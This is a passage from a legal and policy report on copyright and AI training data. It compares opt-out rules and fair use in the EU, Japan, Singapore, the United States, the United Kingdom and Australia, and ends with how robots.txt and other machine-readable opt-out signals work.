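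OpenAI appealed the ruling, and the same summary lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* found it surprising that the Regional Court had not referred the case to the Court of Justice. If the appeal court did so, the Court of Justice would have a dispute in which the training questions could hardly be hypothetical.

### Is an opt-out a forbidden formality?

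Another argument is that the opt-out is itself a prohibited formality. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, the enjoyment and exercise of authors' rights "shall not be subject to any formality". Registration is the standard example, and another is the copyright notice that American law once required, without which an author could lose protection. Under Article 4 of the EU directive, an author cannot stop a company from training on her work unless she takes a step such as adding a machine-readable signal.

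The usual reply is that the signal is a condition of an exception, not of copyright. The treaty lets countries make exceptions to the reproduction right if they pass the three-step test, and where an exception applies, the author has no right to enforce against that use. An author who has not reserved her rights still owns her copyright and can sue a pirate publisher, or a developer whose chatbot prints her chapters.

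The treaty's text supports this reply. Article 10bis allows countries to let newspapers reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the right to do so is "expressly reserved". So the states that wrote the ban on formalities did not think it ruled out every opt-out. One could object that they explicitly allowed this opt-out for a narrow kind of work, and that others need the same explicit permission.

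The reply cannot rest on the label "exception" alone. A government could use that label for a law allowing anyone to copy any book unless its author had entered it in a state register, but the law would in effect require registration. Article 4 differs because owners who don't opt out lose control over only one kind of use. That difference will shrink if that use becomes one of the main ways to earn money from writing or pictures.

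The Court of Justice has shown some suspicion of rules that rely on authors' silence. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), it held that EU law did not allow a French scheme that let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. The Court said that silence could count as consent only if authors had actually been informed of the planned use. Citing Article 5(2), it added that they must be able to stop the use without certain formalities. France had no exception to rely on, so the ruling does not settle how the Court would treat Article 4, under which developers need no consent.

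The reply therefore refutes the claim that every opt-out breaks the treaty, but it is a better defense of some forms of opt-out than others. An author can add a line of ordinary prose to a website with little effort. Meeting Poland's demand for a particular format and metadata takes considerably more work, and that demand is closer to the registration systems that the treaty was meant to abolish.

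## Japan, Singapore and the United States: training without asking

In Japan, Singapore and the United States, owners cannot make AI training unlawful just by objecting to it, but they can make it harder, and sometimes unlawful, by controlling access to their works.

### Japan: copying without enjoyment

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, allows anyone to use a work, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. "Enjoyment" means what a reader gets from a novel or a listener from a song. The article lists data analysis as an example of a use that doesn't involve enjoyment. The exception normally covers a company that copies a million novels to adjust a model's weights, even for profit, because the company isn't copying them for anyone to read.

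Developers defend this rule by arguing that people buy a novel to read it, so a copy that nobody reads doesn't lose the novelist a sale. That argument worked well when applied to the search and analysis software that legislators had in mind in 2018. It is weaker when applied to a model that writes novels, but the wording of the article covers both.

In March 2024, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which administers Japanese copyright law, published guidance on AI noting that a developer can have two purposes at once. If a company trains a model further on one illustrator's pictures so that it will produce recognisable parts of them, the company also wants people to enjoy those pictures, and Article 30-4 does not apply. Imitating only the illustrator's style is different, because copyright does not protect style. The agency also excludes retrieval systems whose operators copy articles to show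 users their wording.

Even when a work is not used for enjoyment, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The agency's standard example is copying, without paying, a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The guidance also covers a publisher that lets people read its articles free on the web and sells the same material as organised data through a programming interface. A developer that avoids the fee by scraping the free pages may lose the exception if it copies enough to reproduce the database's creative selection or arrangement, though copying only a few articles would not do that.

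So selling training data can give a newspaper some protection that is unavailable to a novelist with nothing similar to sell. Under the guidance, an owner's objection does not remove a work from the exception. Large numbers of AI-generated works in a similar style do not count as unreasonable prejudice either, although some members of the drafting committee disagreed. The guidance does not bind the courts.

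Japanese creators have objected to the rule and its vagueness. In August 2023, associations of newspaper, magazine and book publishers and of photographers complained jointly that nobody could tell what "unreasonably prejudice" meant. In October 2025, CODA, an anti-piracy group that represents anime and game companies, wrote to OpenAI about its video generator Sora 2. It said that Japanese law generally requires prior permission and that a later opt-out cannot cure an infringement. CODA has a good case where the generator reproduces a protected character, but a weaker one against training alone, because Article 30-4 is an exception to the need for permission.

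### Singapore: lawful access and void contract terms

Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", which section 243 defines to include using a work as an example to improve how a computer program handles that type of data. The Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. The exception covers commercial developers, who do not have to pay the copyright owner.

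The developer must have lawful access to the copy it starts from. Under the Act's illustrations, someone who gets around a paywall or breaches a database's terms of use does not have lawful access. The developer may use its copies only for the analysis, and may supply them to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research. A group that gave away a dataset of copied pictures would therefore have trouble relying on section 244. If a model's weights contain a memorised picture, releasing the weights might also count as supplying a copy.

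A developer may not knowingly use a pirated copy, except for purposes that regulations may prescribe. If the copy came from a flagrantly infringing website, the developer must also show that it could not reasonably have known the site was flagrantly infringing.

Section 187 makes a contract term void to the extent that it excludes or restricts this permitted use. Suppose a medical publisher's subscription terms forbid subscribers from sharing passwords or using articles to train AI. A developer that pays for its own subscription can ignore the training ban, but one that borrows a password has no lawful access. A limit of 50 downloads a day would be harder to classify, because the publisher could say it protects its servers and the developer could say it indirectly bans analysis.

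A medical publisher can still refuse to sell a developer a subscription, or charge more for one, so developers and the government can say that owners are paid for access, though not separately for training. That argument is reasonable for a medical publisher, but being able to charge for access does little for a blogger or an illustrator who needs to show work free to attract customers. In 2024, a Singapore government agency asked local writers whether a state-backed language model could train on their work. Many objected, partly because they had heard little about payment or safeguards. Their response suggests that some creators want to be asked even where the law does not require it.

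### The four fair-use factors

American developers rely on fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, quotes the four fair use factors from the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's value or potential market.

Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character. Commercial use counts against the developer, but less so the more transformative the use is. Under the second factor, a novel gets more protection than a factual summary. Developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them under the third factor, but judges may accept this if the purpose requires it and the public never sees the copies. Most AI cases depend mainly on the first and fourth factors.

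In a 1994 case about a song parody, the US Supreme Court said that being refused permission does not count against fair use. This is the main difference from the EU, where a valid objection ends the commercial exception.

### Thomson Reuters v Ross

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training concerned Ross Intelligence, a small legal search company that wanted to train its software on Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, so Ross bought training material from another company.

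That company, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions. Its writers framed the questions using thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The software learned from the memos which passages answered which questions. It showed users passages from the opinions, which nobody owns, but not the headnotes. These facts come from the appeal judgment, Montgomery-Reeves's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026).

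The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. It held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Training was only an intermediate step towards a rival service, and the court called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

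The court's own summary of its holding rests on the competition between two products with much the same purpose. Some reports describe the ruling too broadly. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says the court ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which the court's summary does not say. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted that Ross's system was not generative, that legal summaries are relatively uncreative, and that Ross competed more directly with its source than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do.

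The same court had favoured fair use in April 2026 in a case about UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes that republished copyrighted standards governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that UpCodes copied word for word but did so to tell people what the law is, a distinct purpose, and that the standards body had not proved it lost its market. Ross lost even though its copying was less visible, so how much of a work the public sees is evidently not decisive.

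Copyright owners hope to use the ruling against makers of generative models, as the title of Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) suggests. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, but the main suits against developers of language models are in California and New York, where judges may follow its reasoning but don't have to.

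### Bartz, Kadrey and pirated books

In the same week of June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that the language model training in their cases was fair use, but they disagreed on most of the other major issues.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books Anthropic had copied to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and later bought and scanned print books. Judge William Alsup found the training highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also approved the scanning of books Anthropic had bought. But he treated the permanent library of pirated books as a separate use and refused to excuse it (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

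Under Alsup's approach, a developer can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without the author's consent, and the author gets a share of that copy's price.

*Kadrey v. Meta* involved thirteen authors whose books Meta had also taken from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria considered the downloads in light of their ultimate purpose, training, so unlike Alsup he did not treat them as a separate infringement. He still considered piracy relevant, and a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them remained open. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had no evidence of it. The ruling covered only those thirteen authors.

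How piracy should affect fair use is still disputed. In its brief in the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues against treating this as a distinct use and for considering it under the fourth factor. Alsup's approach seems easier to apply, because a company that wants to keep a library can buy one. But it could penalise a developer that keeps its pirated copies more than one that deletes them after training, even though both took the same books from the same place.

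### What counts as harm to the market

Owners describe three kinds of harm. In the simplest, a model reproduces a book, so readers don't need to buy it. Chhabria rejected this claim because Meta's model could not be made to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book.

**Lost licence fees.** Owners argue that developers who can train for free won't pay for licences. Chhabria thought this argument circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. The Copyright Alliance answers that a robust market for training licences exists. Sag replies that developers sign many of these deals to get access to material or avoid a lawsuit, and that nobody could license works on the scale of the internet. The deals are ambiguous evidence, because the price of a private archive with daily updates is a poor guide to what a developer would pay to use pages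 it can already download.

A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones that don't copy any particular book, and readers may buy those instead of the originals. Chhabria considered this harm, called market dilution, potentially the strongest argument for copyright owners and suggested that it would often defeat fair use if authors proved it. Alsup rejected the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

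The fourth fair use factor, the effect of the use on the market, is broad enough to include dilution, but causation is a bigger problem. If a company removed one romance novelist's books from its training data, the model would probably write romance novels just as well, and her sales would fall by the same amount. The harm comes from training on everyone's books together, which is hard to prove in a lawsuit by one author. A class action or a statute might deal with it better.

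### The Copyright Office and the Justice Department

The U.S. Copyright Office sided with the owners on several of these points in its May 2025 report, a month before the California rulings. It concluded that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if it does not put the works into a model's output, and that copying from pirate sources to produce competing material is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, and thought lost licensing revenue should also count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. It considered knowing use of pirated works a factor against fair use, but not a decisive one.

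It also opposed an opt-out rule, because copyright normally requires consent for uses that the owner controls, and it preferred to let voluntary licensing develop. Judges can consider the report but need not follow it.

On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told a New York court that training language models on written works is fair use. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department called the dilution argument "deeply flawed" because it relies on outputs that infringe nobody's copyright. The department also warned that only the largest companies could afford licence fees. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports its argument that paid licensing would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. The filing surprised key agencies, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn,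 2026).

The worry about small developers deserves some weight, but it also supports cheap collective licences or a statute. A judge has to decide whether particular copies were fair and cannot set an industry-wide price.

The case before that court, *In re OpenAI*, combines suits by authors and news publishers. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from works rather than reproduce them. The publishers say the companies copied without a licence to make competing products. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Judge Sidney Stein allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs on 6 November. The fair-use question was still undecided when Hendrix wrote on 11 November. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side. In its view, training the models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers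 probably is not, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### Paywalls, contracts and technical barriers

Where objecting has no legal effect of its own, an owner has to rely on barriers. The three countries treat them differently.

| Situation | Japan | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner says nobody may train on the work | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | Not a separate factor |
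| The developer accepted a contract that bans training | Possible contract claim, but its force is disputed | The ban is void | Possible contract claim, unless federal copyright law overrides it |
| The developer gets around a paywall | May be unlawful, especially for a database sold for analysis | The exception does not apply | Possible separate claim for circumvention |
| The developer knowingly uses a pirated copy | Not automatically outside the exception | Generally outside the exception | Judges disagree |

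Under Japan's guidance, getting around a site's block on AI crawlers to copy a database of its content may count as unreasonable prejudice if there are signs that the owner plans to sell that database for analysis. A block carries much less legal weight when the owner has no such plan.

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a work. A developer that does so may be liable even if its later training would have been fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers included circumvention claims when they sued Anthropic in October 2026. But Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring robots.txt, because the file contains instructions for crawlers but does not block them.

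American contracts are less reliable. A subscriber who clicks "I agree" to a ban on training may be bound by it, but the operator of a crawler that fetches a public page has probably not agreed to any terms. Some judges also hold that federal copyright law overrides contract claims that merely repeat a claim about copying. Contracts also don't bind outsiders. When Thomson Reuters's headnotes reached Ross through LegalEase, Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with its contracts as well as for copyright infringement.

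### Learning the rule after training

A developer in Singapore can check most of section 244's conditions before it copies anything, because it knows whether it paid for a subscription and whether it plans to share the dataset. Japan's rule is less certain because "unreasonably prejudice" is a matter of degree, but developers can learn from the guidance which databases to avoid. An American developer has to predict how a judge will weigh the four fair use factors, and the relevant market evidence may not exist until its product has been on sale for years.

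Judge Stephanos Bibas, who handled the Ross case in the district court, left fair use for a jury in 2023. In *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) he revised that decision and ruled for Thomson Reuters, remarking that "Wisdom does not always find me". The appeal ruling came six years after Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross had announced in December 2020 that it was closing because of the cost of the lawsuit, so a win would have come too late to save it.

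The risk for large developers is the size of the damages they could owe. American law allows statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Rijo reports that the news publishers suing OpenAI assert rights in 10.8 million works. If a court counted each as a separate eligible work, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. The court might well count fewer, for instance by treating a whole newspaper issue as one work.

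Developers can reasonably argue that fair use suits a changing technology better than a statute would. Japan's legislators wrote Article 30-4 before chatbots could write novels, whereas an American judge can examine what a particular model does and what happened to the market. But the judge sees that evidence only after the developer has copied the works and trained the model. An author who wins may get damages and perhaps an order against further use, but she can no longer refuse the original copying and training.

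## The United Kingdom and Australia: permission as the starting rule

In the United Kingdom and Australia, a company that copies works to train a commercial model generally needs the owners' permission. Neither country has an American-style fair use defence or an exception for commercial text and data mining. Both governments have looked for ways to relax the rule because they want AI investment. British ministers proposed an opt-out exception and later stopped backing it. Australian ministers ruled out a mining exception, but less than a year later a senator published government slides proposing something that looks very similar.

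### Section 29A

Section 29A, added to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act in 2014, is Britain's only exception for data mining. It allows someone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research, and requires them to acknowledge the source where practicable. The researcher may not pass the copies on or use them for anything else without the owner's permission. A publisher cannot remove the exception by contract.

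A university linguist may therefore copy 50,000 novels from a digital library to study how dialogue has changed, but a company that wants the same novels for a chatbot has to license them. The law is less clear if the university trains a model for research and a company later sells it, because the section restricts what researchers do with their copies, and a trained model may not be a copy. RELX, which publishes academic journals, asked the government for guidance stating that such a sale would first need the original owners' permission.

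Some developers also cite section 28A, which allows temporary copies such as those in a browser's cache. These copies must be transient or incidental and have no independent economic significance, so a dataset that a company stores for months is unlikely to qualify.

### Four options and 11,520 responses

In December 2024 the government began a ten-week consultation on four options. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results:

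| Option | Rule on commercial training | Share of respondents preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Permission | 10% |
| 1. Stronger copyright | Permission in all cases, with better enforcement | 81% |
| 2. Broad exception | Free use | Less than any other option |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out and transparency duties | Opt-out | 3% |

The government preferred option 3. Supporters of option 1 mostly wanted help enforcing existing law rather than a big change to it, and especially wanted developers to have a duty to disclose what they had trained on. So about nine in ten respondents wanted to keep the permission rule.

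Most of the 11,520 responses came from the creative side, and many repeated template letters that campaigners had circulated. Officials counted each response separately. These figures therefore don't measure public opinion as a poll would.

The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators' organisations, said that opting out under option 3 would be a heavy burden for individuals and impossible for someone with a large body of work. Several AI developers opposed option 3 because they expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would leave them with too little to train on.

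The UK Government considered both predictions but could not forecast which was more likely. If most owners opted out, developers would still need licences and little would change. If few did, the exception would work like option 2, and owners trying to sell licences would be "competing with free". This made option 3 hard to defend as a compromise. Ministers had promised control to owners and easy access to developers, but the more owners opted out, the less access developers would get.

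The two sides also disagreed about what an opt-out should cover. Many owners wanted it to apply to every copy of a work, so that a photographer who opted out once would be protected wherever the picture appeared. Developers preferred signals attached to a particular web address, which a crawler could check when it copied the material. OpenAI warned that if owners could opt out at any time, it would have to review its data again before each training run.

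### What the government dropped in March 2026

Ministers began to back down in January 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright*, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the government had been wrong to state a preference. They called the change a "reset".

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report, *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026), on 6 March. According to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026), the committee saw the problem as widespread unlicensed use and developers' lack of openness, rather than outdated British copyright law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026) explains that the committee wanted the government to rule out a commercial text and data mining exception with an opt-out, and to publish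 a final decision within 12 months, because continued uncertainty was holding back licensing. That reasoning seems right, since a developer that expects Parliament to make training free has little reason to buy a licence now.

In its report of 18 March, which Parliament had required by law, the UK government said that a broad copyright exception with an opt-out "is no longer the government's preferred way forward". It did not rule the exception out or choose another option, and the permission rule remains unchanged. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change in its headline, since ministers withdrew their support for a proposal that had never become law.

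The government published an economic impact assessment on the same day, covering how each option might affect copyright owners, AI developers and AI users. Ministers admitted that their evidence was "limited and uncertain". They did not know whether changing copyright law would bring much AI investment to Britain, or how much the country would gain from it. They also could not tell how an exception would affect licensing, because most training would probably still take place in countries with looser rules. They decided not to change the law until they were confident that a reform would work. In the meantime, they proposed to develop best practice on transparency and leave licensing to the market.

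By autumn the government had still not made a decision. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries that the government had yet to say what regulation it intended, and asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Even a strict permission rule may do little about models trained abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the London company Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that the training infringed its copyright, but dropped the claim during the trial because it could not show that any of the training had taken place in Britain.

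Getty's remaining copyright argument was about importing the model. Under British law, someone who imports an "infringing copy" can be liable if they know or have reason to believe it is one. An article made abroad can count as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy, because training it in Britain would have meant copying Getty's pictures without permission.

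The High Court rejected the argument in November 2025. It accepted that a model could be an "article" even though it is not a physical object, but held that an infringing copy must contain or reproduce the work. There was no evidence that Stable Diffusion contained any of Getty's pictures, and it was not enough that Stability had copied them during training.

The result might differ for a model that has memorised its training data. The Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. In its consultation response, the Publishers Association cited evidence that a model had reproduced text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. An owner with such evidence could use the import rules, but an owner whose work was only used to train the model could not.

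The judgment was under appeal in March 2026. If Getty won on this point, British copyright could apply to many foreign models when someone brought them into the country, whether or not the models had memorised anything. Some copyright owners wanted Parliament to achieve the same result by requiring every model on the British market to comply with British copyright law. The UK Government declined for now, because developers might delay their models, remove features or leave the market, which would also hurt British start-ups that build on those models.

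So the permission rule mainly affects companies that cannot easily move their training abroad. A large developer can train in the United States and sell the result in London. A British start-up that adapts an existing model using specialist documents is more likely to copy them at home, for which it needs licences. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said in its response that developers would train on British data whatever the law said, and Britain would miss the economic benefit. That is a little overstated, because owners who can refuse at home may still sell licences abroad, but the Getty judgment shows why ministers worry about it.

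### Australia's promises

In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining. Thomson Geer's *The copyright dilemma of AI* (2025) describes the exception as a new form of fair dealing, the Australian system of exceptions for particular purposes.

The attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, rejected a mining exception on 26 October 2025. She said in *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges* that such an exception would let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission". She also said that a government advisory group would examine whether the Copyright Act needed a new paid collective licensing system for AI, so some change to the permission rule remained possible. The government repeated in April 2026 that it was not considering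 a mining exception, according to the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quotes his promise that no company should build or train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control", including control of the work's price. He called anything less theft. The Melbourne lawyer Jessica Bell read the proposed reforms as an express ban on training without authorisation.

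But the government was also consulting on statutory licensing, collective licensing and voluntary deals, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*. Under a statutory licence, the artist can't refuse the use or set the price, so that option conflicted with the prime minister's promise.

### The two leaked models

On 15 September 2026, independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of confidential consultation slides titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two models. Suppose an illustrator in Hobart shows her pictures on her own website and on Instagram, and doesn't belong to a collecting society.

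Under the **deals model**, a developer first signs paid deals with companies that own rights, such as publishers and record labels. Once it has enough of them, it may train on any other Australian material that is not digitally protected. The illustrator's pictures become available because other people have signed contracts, and the developer never has to contact her. The effect on owners depends heavily on how the law defines "enough". If it counted only the number of deals, a developer could sign small ones with a few willing companies and get everyone else's work as well. Requiring the deals to cover a large share of each creative field would give more owners a chance to negotiate.

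In the collective model, the developer instead signs with a collecting society or another organisation of rightholders, which grants access to its members' work and to the work of non-members in the same industry. This is a form of extended collective licence, which covers non-members unless they opt out. The illustrator still doesn't negotiate, but an organisation that represents other illustrators does, and she should in principle be able to claim a share of the fee.

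Under both models, an artist who wants to refuse must "digitally protect" her work. It is unclear what this would involve, because no legislative text had appeared by 2 November, according to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a group of creative industry bodies. A group of creators' organisations fears it could mean burdensome registries or technical signals such as robots.txt. If a signal were enough, the illustrator could add one to her own website, but on Instagram she would depend on whatever setting the platform offered.

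"Protect" could also mean a barrier, such as a login page or a paywall. That would be much worse for her, because she shows her pictures publicly to attract customers. Neither method would cover copies on other people's websites or scans of a printed book. A registry could cover those copies, but developers would have the same trouble matching files to entries as under the registry proposed for the EU.

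### An opt-out exception under another name?

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on" and said it was exactly what the government had ruled out. In a letter to the prime minister on 19 October, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 other signatories called the plan a broad mining exception "in all but name". Only two of the other signatories were specifically Australian organisations. The table compares the leaked models with present law and the British proposal.

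| Rule | If the illustrator does nothing | What the developer must do first | What she is paid if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present law in both countries | Training is unlawful | Get her permission | Nothing, because nobody may train on her work |
| British option 3 | Training is lawful | Have lawful access and check for an opt-out | Nothing |
| Australian deals model | Training is lawful | Sign enough deals with other owners | Uncertain, perhaps something from a fund |
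| Australian collective model | Training is lawful | Sign with an organisation in her field | A share of the fee, if the money reaches non-members |

The critics are right that both Australian models would reverse the default. For an artist outside any deal, the deals model is very close to the British proposal, because the developer's payments go to other people. The creators' letters mention a possible fund for everyone else, which would help only if it were large enough to pay them a meaningful amount.

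The label fits the collective model less well, because the developer has to agree a price with an organisation that could refuse unless the law forced it to accept. An illustrator who had never heard of the scheme might still receive some money.

The government could reasonably say that it has kept its promise of October 2025, because Rowland had defined a mining exception as free use and neither model allows free use. The plan would be much harder to reconcile with what the prime minister said in July, because under either model an artist who does nothing controls neither the use of her work nor its price, and an artist who objects may not be able to protect every copy. Pocock similarly complained in the Senate that the government was telling the public one thing and proposing another in its consultation.

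The creators' letters also raise objections under international treaties, and one of the better ones concerns the fund. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund for Australians alone would breach Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires equal treatment for American owners. The government could fix this by opening the fund to foreigners, but the same money would then be shared among far more people.

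Two other warnings in the letters are hard to reconcile. The News/Media Alliance and its co-signatories fear that developers would use Australia to "launder infringement worldwide" by training on everyone's work there and exporting the models. The Digital Creators Coalition predicts that Australian-trained models would be shut out of Europe and the United States, which would leave developers little reason to use Australia this way. The Getty judgment makes the first fear more plausible, at least for exports to Britain, since the High Court did not treat a foreign model as infringing just because of how the developer had trained it.

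### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

AI companies have linked investment to copyright law. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, met Australian officials in the week of the leak. She reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia while the copyright barriers remain.

Anthropic's position is milder. It has not asked for an exemption, according to Hamilton Locke, but says it cannot efficiently find the many smaller copyright owners and license their work. It has made legal certainty a condition of substantial investment. Even so, it signed its first Australian data centre deal around the time of the leak. Information Age reports that Anthropic expects to run its Claude models there but not to train them unless the law changes. OpenAI had signed an Australian data centre deal the year before. The permission rule has therefore not kept AI companies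 out of Australia, but it may well be stopping them from training models there.

Anthropic has a point about small owners, because finding the Hobart illustrator and thousands like her could cost more than their licences are worth. The argument is weaker for music, where songwriters already license through the collecting society APRA AMCOS. The society says that no major AI platform has asked it for a licence in Australia in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, invited developers to say what they needed and negotiate a price. A developer that has not approached the one body representing most songwriters has little basis for saying that licensing them is impossible.

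### The state of the bill

According to *AI is learning from creators' work* (Bansal, 2026), the government was still consulting in early December 2026 and expected to have draft legislation in early 2027. Neither leaked model is law, and the government has not publicly committed to either.

On 24 November a joint parliamentary committee recommended a way to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply, but it did not say how the payments would work. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the conservative opposition supports some kind of change, although Cash attacked the slides two months earlier, and that the music industry remains opposed.

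According to Bansal, the recommendation concerns companies that train large language models in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet train there, so creators would get little from the scheme unless the new law persuaded developers to move some of their training to the country. This helps explain why the government treats payment and investment as one problem. It could try to charge for models trained elsewhere, but developers might then withdraw their products, a risk that also worried British ministers.

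Some creators may sue without waiting for the bill. On 20 November the law firm Shine Lawyers opened an investigation into a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal points out that a payment scheme would let developers train on creative work if they paid, whereas claimants in a class action would argue that the training should not have happened without consent. The claimants would have to connect the copying to Australia. If the developers did all of it on American servers, the claimants could face much the same problem as Getty.

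## How machine-readable opt-outs work and where they fail

An opt-out rule needs a form of objection that software can detect, because nobody at an AI company reads the billions of pages its crawlers fetch. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) compares ten proposals for such signals. Most apply to a place on the web, such as a site or a page, but others apply to the work itself, so they can still apply when someone copies it elsewhere.

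### Reading a robots.txt file

The oldest signal is robots.txt, which dates from 1994. A photographer might put this one at the root of her website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /photos/

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first line names GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. The slash on the second line stands for every address on the site, so GPTBot is not allowed to fetch anything. CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, may fetch her price list and blog but nothing in the photos folder. The asterisk stands for every crawler she has not named, and these may fetch the whole site.

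Any new crawler falls under the asterisk and may take her pictures until she hears of it and adds its name. Deleting the last two lines would not help, because the protocol permits anything a file does not forbid. She could write "Disallow: /" under the asterisk and admit the search engines she wants by name. That would make her site opt-in, but it would also shut out every new search engine until she added it.

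A robots.txt file controls fetching, but it can't admit a crawler while refusing one use of what it collects. As the Japanese blog AI観測ラボ explains in *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), owners get around this by setting different rules for different crawlers. For instance, they can block GPTBot and admit OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI runs for ChatGPT's search. Not all crawlers obey the file. A site can also put instructions in a page's code or in the header its server sends with a picture, but a redirect can lose them.

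### Refusing a use rather than a crawler

Newer formats let an owner refuse a particular use, whichever company is behind the crawler.

| Format | What an owner can express | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) | No text and data mining, with an optional link to licence terms | Final version since 2024, few users |
| Content Signals (Cloudflare) | Yes or no to search, AI answers and training | In use |
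| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | Permission, terms and price for each use | Version 1.0 since November 2025 |
| CC signals (Creative Commons) | Conditions for using a collection | No file format as of April |
| ai.txt (Spawning) | No AI training | Apparently abandoned in 2025 |
| AI Preferences (IETF) | Yes or no to search, AI answers and training | Draft |
| Shared training signal (four AI developers) | No training | Not yet in operation |

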